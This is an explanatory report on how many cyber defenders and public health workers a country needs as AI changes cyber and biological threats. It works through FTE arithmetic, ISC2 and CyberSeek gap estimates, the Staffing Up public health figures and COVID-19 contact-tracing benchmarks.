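# Sizing, training and keeping a defensive workforce for AI-enabled cyber and biological threats

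## Who the defenders are and how a workforce is counted

A defensive workforce is the people who protect a society against deliberate attack. Artificial intelligence (AI) particularly affects two such workforces, the people who defend computer networks and the people who detect, contain and treat infectious disease. Governments have to decide well in advance how many of each to train and pay, because it takes years to become a security engineer or an epidemiologist. The calculation is simple, but the data are often poor, and many come from the United States, whose pay, employers and health system differ from those of most other countries.

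### The two workforces

Cyber defenders work in organisations such as banks, hospitals, water companies and government ministries, and in the firms that sell them security services. Some work in a security operations centre, a team that watches networks for attacks and starts the response. Others look for vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an intruder can exploit) and install patches to fix them. When an intruder gets in, incident responders cut off the affected machines, work out what happened and restore systems from backups. Security engineers design systems that are hard to break into. In a small firm, one network administrator may do all of this on top of another job, and it is unclear whether a count of cyber defenders should include that person.

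Few of the people who defend against biological threats would call themselves defenders. Epidemiologists study who is falling ill, where and why, and laboratory staff identify the organism responsible. Disease investigators interview patients and do contact tracing, which means finding and advising people exposed to someone with an infectious disease. Biosafety officers keep dangerous organisms from escaping or going missing from laboratories. Doctors and nurses treat the sick. Nearly all of these people would do the same work in a natural outbreak, and they might not know for some time whether an outbreak was natural.

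Researchers have not agreed on whom to count. *No Two Workforces Are the Same* (Watts, Bowles and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 82 publications that counted public health workers and found that most used their own definition. Some counted the employees of particular agencies, others counted people by occupation, degree or function, and one included anyone who spent at least half an hour a week on public health work. The review covered population health work and excluded individual patient care, so the hospital staff who would treat the victims of an attack need a separate count.

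These differences make comparisons between countries unreliable. Watts and colleagues collected national figures that include 104 public health workers per 100,000 people in the United States (2012), 71 in England (2014), 26 in Germany (2000) and 7 in Eritrea (2015). Eritrea very probably has far fewer than the other three. But the fourfold difference between the United States and Germany may reflect which occupations were counted, and the twelve years between the two counts, as much as the number of people at work.

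### What AI does to the threat

AI can help attackers by doing part of the work, so that the same people can attack more often, and by supplying skills they lack. There is evidence of both in cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an intrusion in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work and humans stepped in only at critical decisions. It also describes underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled criminals. The report leaves open whether AI has increased the overall scale of attacks, because better detection can also raise the number recorded.

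AI capabilities have improved since that evidence closed in late 2025. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, gives the first findings of a panel that the General Assembly set up. One of its examples is CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Defenders can use the same skill. At Mozilla, which makes Firefox, monthly security fixes rose from 20 or 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after its developers brought in advanced models.

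Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects more of the same kind of attack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it thought AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the agency has since reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, none of them exploiting a new kind of weakness. This suggests that a country will need much the same cyber professions as before, with more work for them to do.

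The evidence on biological threats is thinner. AI systems can explain published science, tailor it to the person asking and help when an experiment fails. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Such help could let more people attempt an attack. An attacker must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how much those obstacles protect against an attack. Experiments have not settled the question, partly because laws and treaties restrict realistic trials, so researchers often measure how much AI helps with harmless stand-in tasks.

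According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse of their models, and a major AI-enabled attack may be possible within months or years. The United Nations panel agreed that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but said the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The two assessments differ in tone, but both may well be right. Planners can't calculate an expected workload just from knowing that an attack is possible, because they would also need a rate of attacks per year. They can instead choose a size of outbreak to prepare for and staff for that. Most of the people hired on that basis would be just as useful against a natural epidemic.

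### Steady demand and sudden demand

Thousands of organisations need cyber defence every day. Each has its own network to watch and patches to install, and a bank's security team does not protect a nearby hospital unless someone has arranged it. Demand for cyber defenders therefore depends largely on how many organisations there are and how much each has to protect.

Outbreak response can be quiet for years, and then demand can rise quickly. If a new disease produces 50 cases a day, each patient names ten contacts, and cases double every week, tracers must reach 500 people a day at the start and 2,000 a day two weeks later. Planners for this kind of work distinguish baseline staff, the permanent staff an organisation needs in normal times, from surge staff, the people it adds temporarily to meet an emergency. A health department with 20 permanent disease investigators that takes on 80 temporary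 ones for an epidemic has a baseline of 20 and a surge of 80.

Both fields have routine work and surges, so the contrast is one of degree. A serious flaw in widely used software can send thousands of organisations looking for the same specialists in the same week, and public health departments deal with food poisoning and tuberculosis even in an ordinary year. Still, governments are tempted to economise in quiet years. Full-time staff in US local health departments fell by roughly 16% between 2008 and 2019 while the population grew by about 8%, according to *Enumeration of the Public Health Workforce in New York State*, which works out to about 22% fewer staff per resident just before COVID-19.

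*Assessment of Epidemiology Capacity in State Health Departments* (Arrazola and Auer, 2022) found that US state health departments had 23% more epidemiologists in 2021 than in 2017, and that staff working on the COVID-19 response made up most of the increase. Treating the 2021 total as the baseline would have overestimated what the states could do once the emergency money ran out.

### The units and the accounting rule

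The basic unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one person employed full time for a year. Two half-time nurses make one FTE. The unit matters most for round-the-clock work. Staffing one desk in a security operations centre day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. If a full-time analyst is available for about 1,800 hours after holidays, sickness and training, the desk needs nearly five FTEs.

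The workforce gap is the number of workers judged necessary minus the number now working. A department that needs 60 investigators and has 45 has a gap of 15. The department can check the 45 against its payroll, but someone has to judge how many it needs, and such judgements rarely imply a surplus. Watts and colleagues found 25 studies that assessed how large a public health workforce ought to be, and only one projected a surplus.

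Shortages may really be that common, but some of the methods were almost certain to find them. One approach in the review calculates how many workers the United Kingdom would need if every region matched the one with the most. That calculation will always find a gap unless staffing is already equal everywhere. Another approach is to ask the people in charge. State epidemiologists told Arrazola and Auer that they needed 2,196 positions on top of the existing 4,136. They know the work better than an outside analyst does, but they also have an interest in a larger department.

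Attrition is the share of staff who leave in a year, for any reason, including retirement. If 15 people out of 100 leave, attrition is 15%. With that, one line of arithmetic carries a workforce from one year to the next:

next year's staff = this year's staff × (1 − attrition) + new hires who finish training and take a post

A hypothetical cybersecurity agency has 100 staff and annual attrition of 15%. The first part of the rule gives 100 × 0.85 = 85 people who stay. During the year, 40 people start a training course, 30 finish it, and 20 of those take a post at the agency. Only those 20 count as new staff, so next year's total is 85 + 20 = 105.

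If the agency keeps hiring 20 people a year and attrition stays at 15%, its growth slows because more people leave each year as the staff grows. After five years it has about 119 people. Growth stops at about 133 people (20 ÷ 0.15), the steady state at which yearly departures equal yearly hires. If attrition were 10%, the steady state would be 200 people with the same yearly hiring.

Whether a departure counts depends on whose workforce it is. An analyst who moves from a hospital to a bank is a loss to the hospital but not to the country. A national planner therefore needs the rate at which people leave the occupation or emigrate. An average of employers' attrition rates will overstate it. The rule assumes that new hires stay until the end of their first year. If three of the agency's 20 recruits quit within months, it ends the year with 102 people instead of 105.

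### What a headcount leaves out

Converting headcount into FTEs adjusts for differences in hours but not in skill. *Alignment of Epidemiology Practice and Academic Competencies through Effective Collaboration* cites a 2003 Institute of Medicine estimate that 80% of the US public health workforce had little or no formal training in public health or in their own specialty. The figure is old and leaves out what people had learned on the job, but it shows that a total is a poor guide to how many workers could lead an outbreak investigation. Cyber defence has the same problem, because ten people who can sort alerts cannot replace one who can safely restart a water plant's control system.

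Location also matters, more for some jobs than for others. New York State has 62 counties and more than twenty million people, and a single local health department serves the 8.3 million who live in five of those counties. A statewide total could look adequate while a rural county had nobody to send to a suspected outbreak. Laboratory technicians and nurses have to be where the samples and patients are. Much cyber work can be done remotely, so a national total is somewhat more meaningful for cyber workers.

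New staff also take up experienced colleagues' time. Suppose all 100 people at the invented agency were experienced, and each recruit does half as much work as an experienced person in the first year but takes up a fifth of an experienced person's time in training and checking. Each recruit then adds only 0.3 of an experienced worker, so the 20 recruits add 6. With the 85 people who stayed, the agency can do the work of 91, so its output has fallen by 9% even though its headcount has risen from 100 to 105.

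In a surge, supervising recruits can take up all of the experienced staff's time. If a health department has ten experienced contact tracers and takes on 100 recruits, each of whom needs a tenth of an experienced tracer's time, the ten will do nothing but supervise. Simpler tasks and good written scripts would reduce the burden, but the number of recruits a department can absorb in an emergency still depends heavily on how many experienced people it already employed.

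## How many cyber defenders are needed

In 2024 ISC2, a membership organisation for cybersecurity professionals, estimated that the world needed 10.2 million of them and was 4.8 million short. It published no estimate of the shortage the next year. The 2024 estimate came mainly from asking people who work in security how many colleagues they needed. A planner can also count job advertisements, or add up the work and divide it by what one person can do. These methods measure different things, and their answers can differ severalfold.

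### Asking employers

ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) combines an online survey of 15,852 people responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces with estimates for individual countries. ISC2 sells professional certifications, so it benefits when people believe the field is short of qualified staff. Its method therefore needs a close look, though this incentive alone is no reason to dismiss the estimates.

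ISC2 starts with the United States, where official data are good, and combines three kinds of estimate (ISC2, 2024). The first uses survey answers to find the average number of security staff at firms of each size, then multiplies it by the government's count of those firms. For example, if firms with 100 to 499 employees averaged two security staff, and there were 90,000 such firms, they would employ 180,000. The second adjusts outside figures, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of the number of cybersecurity analysts, to fit ISC2's definition. The third projects ISC2's earlier estimates forward. Most other countries had no reliable outside figures, so ISC2 used the US result to fill in that part of their estimates. An error in the US estimate can therefore spread to other countries' estimates, and some of it can carry over into the next year.

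For the shortage itself, ISC2 uses this formula:

workforce gap = (staff employers would like over the next year − current workforce) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

Suppose employers in a small country want 1,300 security staff and have 1,000, and that 150 people will enter the field during the year while 50 leave. The simpler definition from the previous section gives a gap of 300. ISC2 subtracts the net growth of 100, which leaves a gap of 200. It then adds that gap to the current workforce to get a total need of 1,200, which is 100 fewer than employers want. The difference is small when the workforce is barely growing, as in 2024, but it would matter in a country that was training people quickly.

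The gap measures how many more staff organisations need, not how many vacancies they have. The appendix to ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) explains that layoffs and hiring freezes don't change the gap, because an organisation's need stays the same whether or not it has the money to hire. This is a reasonable way to define need, but it means that respondents can say they need any number of staff, regardless of budget.

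The "global" workforce and gap figures cover only some countries, and the two sets differ. The workforce figure of 5.5 million is the sum of 18 countries. The gap also covers China and India, which ISC2 left out of the workforce estimate because it lacked reliable data. The 10.2 million therefore includes the additional workers China and India need, but not the workers they already have. It is also unclear how ISC2 calculated a gap for these two countries, since its formula requires subtracting an estimate of the current workforce.

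China and India account for 3.12 million of the 4.76 million workforce gap and about 80% of its growth between 2023 and 2024. The other 18 countries had 5.46 million workers and were 1.64 million short, so they lacked 23% of the people they needed, compared with the 47% implied by the headline figures.

ISC2 also counts people rather than full-time equivalents (FTEs). Only 19% of its 2024 respondents spent all of a typical week on security, and about a third spent less than half of it. The midpoints of the bands in ISC2's table give an average of about 63% of the week. If that held for the whole workforce, 5.5 million people would do the work of about 3.4 million FTEs. It is unclear whether respondents who asked for more colleagues had full-time or part-time ones in mind.

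ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (December 2025), which drew on 16,029 respondents, does not estimate the workforce gap. ISC2 explained that respondents now put the need for critical skills ahead of the need for more people. This seems an odd reason to stop publishing an estimate, because a team can lack both, and 64% of respondents had already called skills gaps the more serious problem in 2024, when ISC2 did publish one. The treatment of China and India in the earlier estimates would have been a better reason to stop.

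ISC2 does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December, so a planner who wants an ISC2 estimate of the workforce gap has to use one from 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, said in October that hiring needs where AI meets cybersecurity remained uncertain, and that nobody had yet answered how AI would affect demand for cybersecurity professionals (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*).

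Other global estimates leave the number uncertain. The consultancy BCG, which surveyed 6,000 people in 48 countries for a 2024 report, put the workforce at 7.1 million, with another 2.8 million jobs unfilled. Its total of 9.9 million is close to ISC2's 10.2 million, but probably by coincidence, given what ISC2's total leaves out. Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs*, lists four published estimates of the shortage, between 2.8 and 4.8 million, and concludes that no one knows the exact number.

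The US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, found much the same problem in the United States. Its *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) described existing counts as a mix of methods and definitions, and proposed giving a lower and an upper bound. A range would suit most planners better than a single figure.

### Counting job postings

Job postings have an advantage over survey answers because employers who advertise a job usually mean to fill it. The best-known US count is CyberSeek, a website run by NICE (a federal programme for cybersecurity education), Lightcast (a labour-market data firm) and CompTIA (which sells IT training and certificates). According to CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025), employers posted 514,359 listings in the 12 months to April 2025, 12% more than in the previous 12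 months. CyberSeek's home page, *Empowering Careers in Cybersecurity*, still gave that figure in late November 2026.

CyberSeek's number is very close to the US gap of 504,307 that ISC2 estimated for 2024, but this is a coincidence. ISC2 estimated how many more people security teams needed, while CyberSeek adds up a year of job advertisements, and employers will have filled many of those jobs long before the year ended. If a listing stayed open for two months on average, about 86,000 would be open on any one day.

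Many listings are also meant to replace someone who left. ISC2 put the US workforce at 1.3 million. If 15% of those people changed employer or quit the field in a year, employers would have to post about 195,000 jobs just to replace them. Frequent job changes can therefore produce a high count of listings even when employers don't want more defenders.

Duplicates add to the problem, because an employer may advertise one job on several sites or once for each city where the recruit could work. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from the recruitment firm CyberSN, counts 392,356 US postings in 2025, using data with duplicates removed. That is well below CyberSeek's total, but the two counts cover different months and define the jobs differently, so the difference does not measure duplication. CyberSeek includes what CompTIA calls adjacent technical positions, meaning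 jobs such as network engineering that require a lot of security skill.

Counts of those mixed jobs are hard to convert into a number of defenders. CompTIA sorted CyberSeek's listings into five categories of security work, and the categories add up to about 1.28 million, two and a half times the number of listings. A typical listing evidently asks for several kinds of work. A planner could not use these categories to work out how many incident responders to train, and adding them together would more than double the estimate of demand.

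Some listings are for unfunded positions, because an employer may advertise before anyone has approved the budget or leave a listing up through a hiring freeze. Neither CyberSeek nor CyberSN separates these from real vacancies, so it is hard to know how much they inflate the totals. Listings also miss staff that employers need but can't fund, which may be the more serious error for national defence. For example, a hospital that needs three security staff but can't afford any will not advertise the jobs.

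CyberSeek also publishes a supply-demand ratio, which was 74% in 2025. CyberSeek's *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map* defines this as the number of available workers relative to employer demand, so there were enough workers for 74% of the jobs. Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023) describes an earlier ratio of 69% as 69 workers for every 100 job openings. The figures fit if "openings" includes filled jobs, because adding the shortfall of 466,000 to the 1.1 million workers Lightcast counted gives about 1.57 million jobs, of which 70% are filled. They don't fit if it means only advertised jobs, because Lightcast counted just 663,434 postings.

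The same calculation with ISC2's US figures for 2024 gives 72%. The two results are close, which is mildly reassuring, but both sets of figures include people who do security work for only part of the week, and ISC2 may have used some of the same official data.

Job postings may be more useful for showing change over time, though the recent evidence is mixed. CyberSN counted 235,786 US postings from January to September 2026, down 26.4% on the same months of 2025 and the lowest in four years. But SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) describes AI Workforce Consortium research in which demand across the G7 grew by 9.5% in the six months to March 2026 compared with a year earlier. Both may be correct, because they cover different months and countries. Postings may fall because staff are staying in their jobs, budgets have shrunk, or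 employers need fewer people. Only the last would reduce the number of defenders a country should plan for.

### People, skills or money

ISC2's change of mind in 2025 reflects a wider dispute about whether security teams lack people, skills or money. The answer matters to a government because each shortage has a different remedy. New recruits need years of training, while existing staff can learn a new skill in less time, but neither recruiting nor retraining helps much if employers have no money for salaries.

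ISC2 stopped estimating the size of the workforce shortage in 2025, but its survey that year suggests the shortage is real. In the survey, 34% of respondents thought their staffing was about right and 4% reported a surplus, which leaves about 62% who were short, down from 67% in 2024. Almost half (47%) said they often felt overwhelmed by their workload.

The surveys probably also miss the organisations in the worst position. ISC2 surveys people responsible for cybersecurity, so an organisation where nobody has that job is unlikely to appear. Only about 10% of its 2025 respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 50 people, although most businesses in most countries are that small.

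The case for skills is strongest in large organisations that already have a team. In the 2025 study, 59% of respondents reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. In 2024, ISC2 found that organisations with critical or significant skills gaps were almost twice as likely to have suffered a material breach as those with none. Missing skills may well have contributed to the breaches, but a team that has just had a breach is also more likely to notice what it doesn't know, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

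SANS Institute, a training company, and its certification arm GIAC reached a similar conclusion from a survey of 947 people. Asked whether "not having the right staff" or "not enough staff" was the greater problem, 60% chose the former. A year earlier the two answers were only four points apart. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) opens by saying that 60% of organisations report that their teams lack the right skills, but respondents were asked only which of the two problems was greater.

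The remaining 40% may also have had serious skills gaps, and many of the 60% may have been short of people. A manager could also choose "not having the right staff" and want to hire somebody else rather than train existing staff. The percentages in the full report, SANS Institute's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), generally leave out people who were unsure. The growth in the gap from four points to twenty is large enough to take seriously, but it shows only which complaint has become more common, not how many people or courses are needed.

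The same SANS Institute survey contains some of the best evidence that the skills gap and the staff shortage are connected. In it, 60% of respondents named lack of time, because of workload, as the greatest barrier to training. A team of five analysts that can't spare one for a week-long course has a skills gap partly because it has too few people. The training would help next month, but the analyst's absence would cause a bigger problem this week.

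Both organisations sell a remedy for the problem they report. Rob Lee, head of research at SANS Institute, argued that the industry should stop counting open positions and invest in the skills of existing staff, which SANS sells courses to improve. In November 2026, ISC2 launched an AI Security Academy (ISC2, 2026), and AI was the skill that respondents to its 2025 survey most often said they needed. This doesn't make either survey wrong, and ISC2's commercial interest can't explain why it moved from reporting a shortage of people to reporting a shortage of skills, because newcomers buy its certificates too. But it would be surprising if either organisation had concluded that employers had enough people with enough training.

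The evidence of budget shortages is harder to dismiss, because neither organisation has an obvious reason to exaggerate them. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 33% of respondents said their organisations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately, and 29% said they could not afford people with the skills they needed. Hiring freezes were reported by 39%, and layoffs by 24%. In the 2024 survey, respondents with a staff shortage most often named lack of budget as its biggest cause (39%), ahead of a lack of qualified talent (35%), which had been the top answer the year before.

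Employers' behaviour also suggests that a lack of candidates was not the main obstacle. In 2024 ISC2's estimate of the US workforce fell by 3% while its estimate of the US gap rose by 4.4%. If employers had mainly lacked candidates, they would probably have bid up pay, yet 20% of the 2025 respondents had received no rise in the past year and 57% had received between 1 and 9%.

Some job seekers found the gap figure hard to accept. Assured (2024) reported that the security specialist Ira Winkler accused ISC2 of "pushing a false narrative of a plentiful job market" at a time when people who had lost their jobs were searching for six months to more than a year. ISC2 had said that the gap was not a count of job openings, but readers who saw only the headline could easily have missed that.

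From a job seeker's point of view, there may be no shortage of defenders. A country can still have too few, because a hospital that can't afford a security engineer is as exposed as one that can't find one, so the evidence on budgets doesn't show that fewer defenders are needed. It suggests that if more people were trained, many of them would not find jobs unless somebody also paid for the posts. Weak hiring of juniors already points to this.

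### Counting the work

A planner can estimate how many defenders are needed from the hours the work takes, without asking employers how many they want. Suppose a country has 1,000 operators of essential services, such as hospitals, power companies and waterworks, and the government wants someone to watch each operator's network day and night. The figures in this example are illustrative.

A seat is a position that must be staffed at all times, or 24 × 7 = 168 hours a week. If a full-time employee works 33 productive hours a week, averaged over the year, each seat takes 168 ÷ 33 = 5.1 full-time equivalents (FTEs). If every operator has its own seat, the country has 1,000 seats to fill and needs about 5,090 FTEs. If 50 shared security operations centres with four seats each do the monitoring instead, it has 200 seats to fill and needs about 1,020 FTEs.

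The 33 hours is an assumption. It corresponds to a 40-hour week with 45 working days a year away from the desk, for example 20 days of holiday, 10 public holidays, 5 days of sickness and 10 of training. That leaves about 1,720 hours a year, a little less than the 1,800 that gave nearly five FTEs for a round-the-clock desk in the previous section. Contracts and holidays vary between countries, and the answer varies with them:

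| Working pattern | Productive hours a week | FTEs per seat | 1,000 separate seats | 200 shared seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour week, 26 days away | 36 | 4.7 | 4,670 | 930 |
| 40-hour week, 45 days away | 33 | 5.1 | 5,090 | 1,020 |
| 35-hour week, 45 days away | 29 | 5.8 | 5,790 | 1,160 |

Handovers between shifts add a little more. With three shifts a day and half an hour of overlap at each change, a seat needs 178.5 hours a week, or 5.4 FTEs at 33 hours each. An employer can replace these assumptions with figures from its own rota and leave records. The headcount depends far more on whether the operators share than on any of these assumptions.

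Sharing a centre saves so many people because someone watching a single operator's network would spend most of the time waiting. Suppose each network produces 12 alerts a day that a person has to review, and each takes ten minutes. That is two hours of work a day for a seat staffed for 24. A shared centre covering 20 operators would have 40 hours of alerts a day, and its four seats would provide 96 hours of staffing, which leaves room for busier days. At 30 alerts per operator, though, the work would take 100 hours and the centre would need more seats. The saving therefore depends on the number of alerts and the time each one takes, and AI may change both.

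Besides monitoring, defenders must install patches and maintain defences. If this takes half an FTE on each operator's own staff, it adds 500 FTEs. A shared centre could not replace all of them, because some of the work requires knowledge of the particular plant or hospital. Serious incidents might add little in a normal year. If each operator has one every four years and each incident takes 300 hours, the 250 incidents a year need 75,000 hours, or about 44 FTEs.

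In total, the country needs about 1,560 FTEs with shared centres and about 5,630 without them. These totals reflect average demand, which understates the need for responders in the worst weeks. If one software flaw let intruders into 200 operators' systems at once, and the response had to be finished within four weeks, the country would need about 455 responders for that month, ten times the number that an ordinary year would justify. It would have to borrow the extra responders from other work or from abroad.

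This comparison also shows that adding up what employers say they want can overstate the national need. Each of the 1,000 operators could truthfully tell a survey that it needed five more analysts to watch its network, for a total of 5,000, when the country might need a fifth of that. Employers answering for themselves have no reason to consider what they could share with others.

Counting the work still requires judgement about which operators need watching at night and how long an analyst should spend on an alert, and a generous planner could reach almost any total. But the assumptions are stated, so a critic can change one and recalculate the total. Readers can't do this with ISC2's workforce gap estimate, although they can question its method.

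### Countries with little data

The estimates are least reliable for poorer countries. ISC2's 2024 figures include only two African countries, Nigeria with 25,620 cybersecurity workers and South Africa with 196,780. In its 2025 study, each country supplied about 1% of respondents, or roughly 160 people. SANS Institute drew 5% of its 947 respondents, or about 47 people, from Africa.

Some of the national figures look doubtful for other reasons. ISC2 put Mexico's workforce at 521,505 and the US workforce at 1,298,804. Given populations of about 130 million and 340 million, Mexico would have slightly more cybersecurity workers per person. That may be true, since definitions of the job are loose, but the difference could just as easily result from applying a US baseline to an economy with a different mix of firms.

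Other writers also introduce errors when they repeat the numbers. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) cites ISC2 for 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in Nigeria, 57,269 in South Africa and 482,985 in the United States. In ISC2's tables, those are the 2023 workforce gaps. ISC2 estimated that year's workforces at 25,574, 177,802 and 1,338,507 respectively, so Gorsky's figure for Nigeria is about a third of ISC2's estimate. Anyone using a national count should check it against ISC2's tables.

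A government without good survey data can still estimate how many defenders it needs from the amount of work to be done. A ministry in Nigeria or Ghana probably has a better list of the country's banks, hospitals and power companies than of its security analysts, and the seat calculation starts with the list of organizations. The ministry would still need local figures for working hours and for the number of alerts a typical network produces, which it could get from a few months of monitoring at a handful of operators.

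## How many public health workers are needed

Planners use different methods to estimate how many baseline and surge staff public health departments need. In 2021 researchers estimated that US state and local departments needed about 183,000 full-time equivalents for their basic work and had about 103,000. Estimates of how many contact tracers the country needed for COVID-19 rose from 100,000 in April 2020 to 928,000 the following winter, largely because there were many more infections to trace.

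### Baseline staff

The Public Health Accreditation Board's *Protecting the Public's Health* (2021) reports the results of Staffing Up, the project that produced the figure of 183,000. The board, which accredits health departments, ran the project with the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity. Both organizations wanted a number that would help departments win funding.

The researchers started from a list of basic services that every community should have. These include infectious disease control, but also environmental health, chronic disease prevention and a good deal of administration. Many of the 183,000 would therefore have other work to do in an outbreak, or would need retraining to help with the response.

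Next, the researchers collected staffing and cost data from 168 local departments in Colorado, Ohio, Oregon and Washington. Departments often pay contractors to do work that employees do elsewhere, so the researchers converted this spending into full-time equivalents (FTEs). For example, if a department spends $400,000 on contractors and an employee costs it $80,000, the contractors count as five more FTEs.

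The researchers used two methods to work out how many staff the departments needed. In Colorado, Oregon and Washington, departments had budgeted from zero to deliver every basic service in full. Ohio's departments had estimated how much of each service they already delivered, and the researchers calculated the hours needed for the rest. In the simplest version of that calculation, if six FTEs deliver 60% of a service, delivering all of it would take ten.

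To extend these results to the whole country, the researchers then tested several characteristics, including how rural an area was and which services its department offered. Population alone predicted staffing needs best, so they used it to estimate the needs of all 2,450 local departments.

The researchers had too little data to do the same for state departments, so they assumed that the split of staff between state and local departments would stay the same. In a 2017 survey, for example, 78% of environmental health staff worked in local departments and 22% in state ones. If local departments needed 50% more environmental health staff, the researchers assumed that state departments did too.

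| Population served | FTEs now | FTEs needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25,000 | 4,000 | 13,000 | 230% |
| 25,000–49,999 | 5,500 | 13,000 | 140% |
| 50,000–99,999 | 7,000 | 15,000 | 110% |
| 100,000–199,999 | 8,500 | 14,500 | 70% |
| 200,000–499,999 | 14,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| 500,000 or more | 33,500 | 51,000 | 50% |
| All local departments | 72,500 | 126,500 | 70% |
| State departments | 31,000 | 57,000 | 80% |
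| Total | 103,000 | 183,000 | 80% |

The report's text in one place gives the increase for state departments as 8%. This must be a misprint, because adding 26,000 FTEs to 31,000 is an increase of about 84%.

The relative gap is much larger in small departments. Those serving fewer than 100,000 people have 23% of local staff but account for 45% of the additional local staff needed. Some of this gap may come from counting each department separately. A county of 15,000 people sometimes needs an epidemiologist, but rarely a full-time one, so several such counties could share one. Officials the researchers interviewed suggested this. Sharing could lower the national total, as with the shared security operations centres in the previous section, though nobody seems to have calculated by how much.

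The estimate has other weaknesses. Departments reported their own shortfalls, and they stood to gain from large ones. In all four states, local departments run local services, so the results may not apply to states that run these services centrally. Only 11 departments in the sample served more than 500,000 people, although departments of that size account for 17,500 of the 54,000 additional local FTEs.

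The estimate for state departments is the least certain. A state laboratory could well serve a much larger local workforce without growing at the same rate. If state departments needed only half the increase in the table, the national gap would be 67,000 FTEs instead of 80,000.

*Staffing Up and Sustaining the Public Health Workforce* (Leider, McCullough and colleagues, 2023) is a peer-reviewed version with the same total. It notes that the 80,000 are in addition to replacements for people who leave or retire. If 10% left each year, a rate chosen here for illustration, a workforce of 183,000 would need 18,300 recruits a year to stay the same size.

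The ratio of staff to population is more useful to other countries than the total. The United States had about 31 of these FTEs per 100,000 people and needed about 56. The ratio applies only to countries where health departments do similar work, and in many places hospitals or a national agency do much of it.

The 183,000 figure also excludes surge staff and the needs of tribal health departments and US territories. A country that met its baseline target would still have to find most of its contact tracers elsewhere.

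### Changes since the estimate

The 103,000 figure is for staffing before COVID-19. The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO, 2025) found that local departments had 20% more FTEs in 2022 than in 2019. A 20% increase on the 136,000 local FTEs that Staffing Up counted, which include those outside the basic services, would be about 27,000 FTEs.

Much of the growth was temporary. The number of full-time employees rose by 7% and the number of contract workers by 175%. Departments in small jurisdictions, which had the largest relative gaps, grew little or not at all.

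In March 2025 the US health department announced plans to cut 10,000 of its own workers and blocked $11.4 billion it had already approved for the states, according to CIDRAP's *State, local public health officials grapple with fallout from funding, job cuts*. Judges temporarily restored the money, but some local departments had already dismissed staff. The Nation's Health reported that Dallas County had laid off 11 full-time and 10 part-time workers who monitored infectious disease and vaccinated children.

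The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had about 3,600 fewer staff by May 2026 than in autumn 2024, a fall of roughly 28%. The figure comes from *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) by Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for more public health funding, but a fall in headcount is fairly easy to check. Cuts at the CDC can also reduce local staffing, because about 80% of its domestic funding goes to state and local partners, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*.

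NACCHO's count ends in 2022, before the cuts, so it cannot show whether local departments now have more or fewer staff than in 2019. A planner should treat the gap of 80,000 as a rough estimate of the shortage and recount current staff.

### Estimates for a surge

COVID-19 contact tracing is the best-documented case of a public health surge. *A National Plan to Enable Comprehensive COVID-19 Case Finding and Contact Tracing* (Watson, Cicero et al., April 2020) proposed adding 100,000 tracers in the United States at a cost of $3.6 billion, or $36,000 each.

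Watson and colleagues arrived at 100,000 tracers by comparing places that were already tracing contacts. New Zealand had 4 tracers per 100,000 people, Iceland about 7 and Wuhan 81, while Massachusetts planned to have 15. The United States would need 13,000 tracers at New Zealand's rate, about 50,000 at the Massachusetts rate and more than 265,000 at Wuhan's. Watson and colleagues thought 50,000 would be too few because the virus had already spread widely and testing was inadequate, so they doubled it as a starting point. The result was a reasonable guess, but it wasn't based on a calculation of the work involved.

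Another common benchmark, from NACCHO, was 30 contact tracers per 100,000 people in a pandemic, twice the 15 it recommended for normal times. NASHP's *How States Are Ramping Up Their COVID-19 Contact Tracing Capacity* (2020) converted this rate into 98,460 tracers nationwide. That total is close to the estimate of 100,000 tracers, but this is only weak confirmation because both figures come from doubling 15 per 100,000.

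Even the normal-times benchmark of 15 contact tracers per 100,000 people, or about 49,000 nationwide, was far above what the country had. George Washington University's *New Tool Will Help Public Health Officials Estimate the Need* (2020) reports that state health officials estimated departments had only a few thousand tracers before the pandemic. It also announced a calculator for contact tracing staff. The GW Hatchet's *Researchers develop tool to determine number of contact tracers needed to reopen* (2020) explains that the calculator started from the benchmark and added tracers according to the number of cases.

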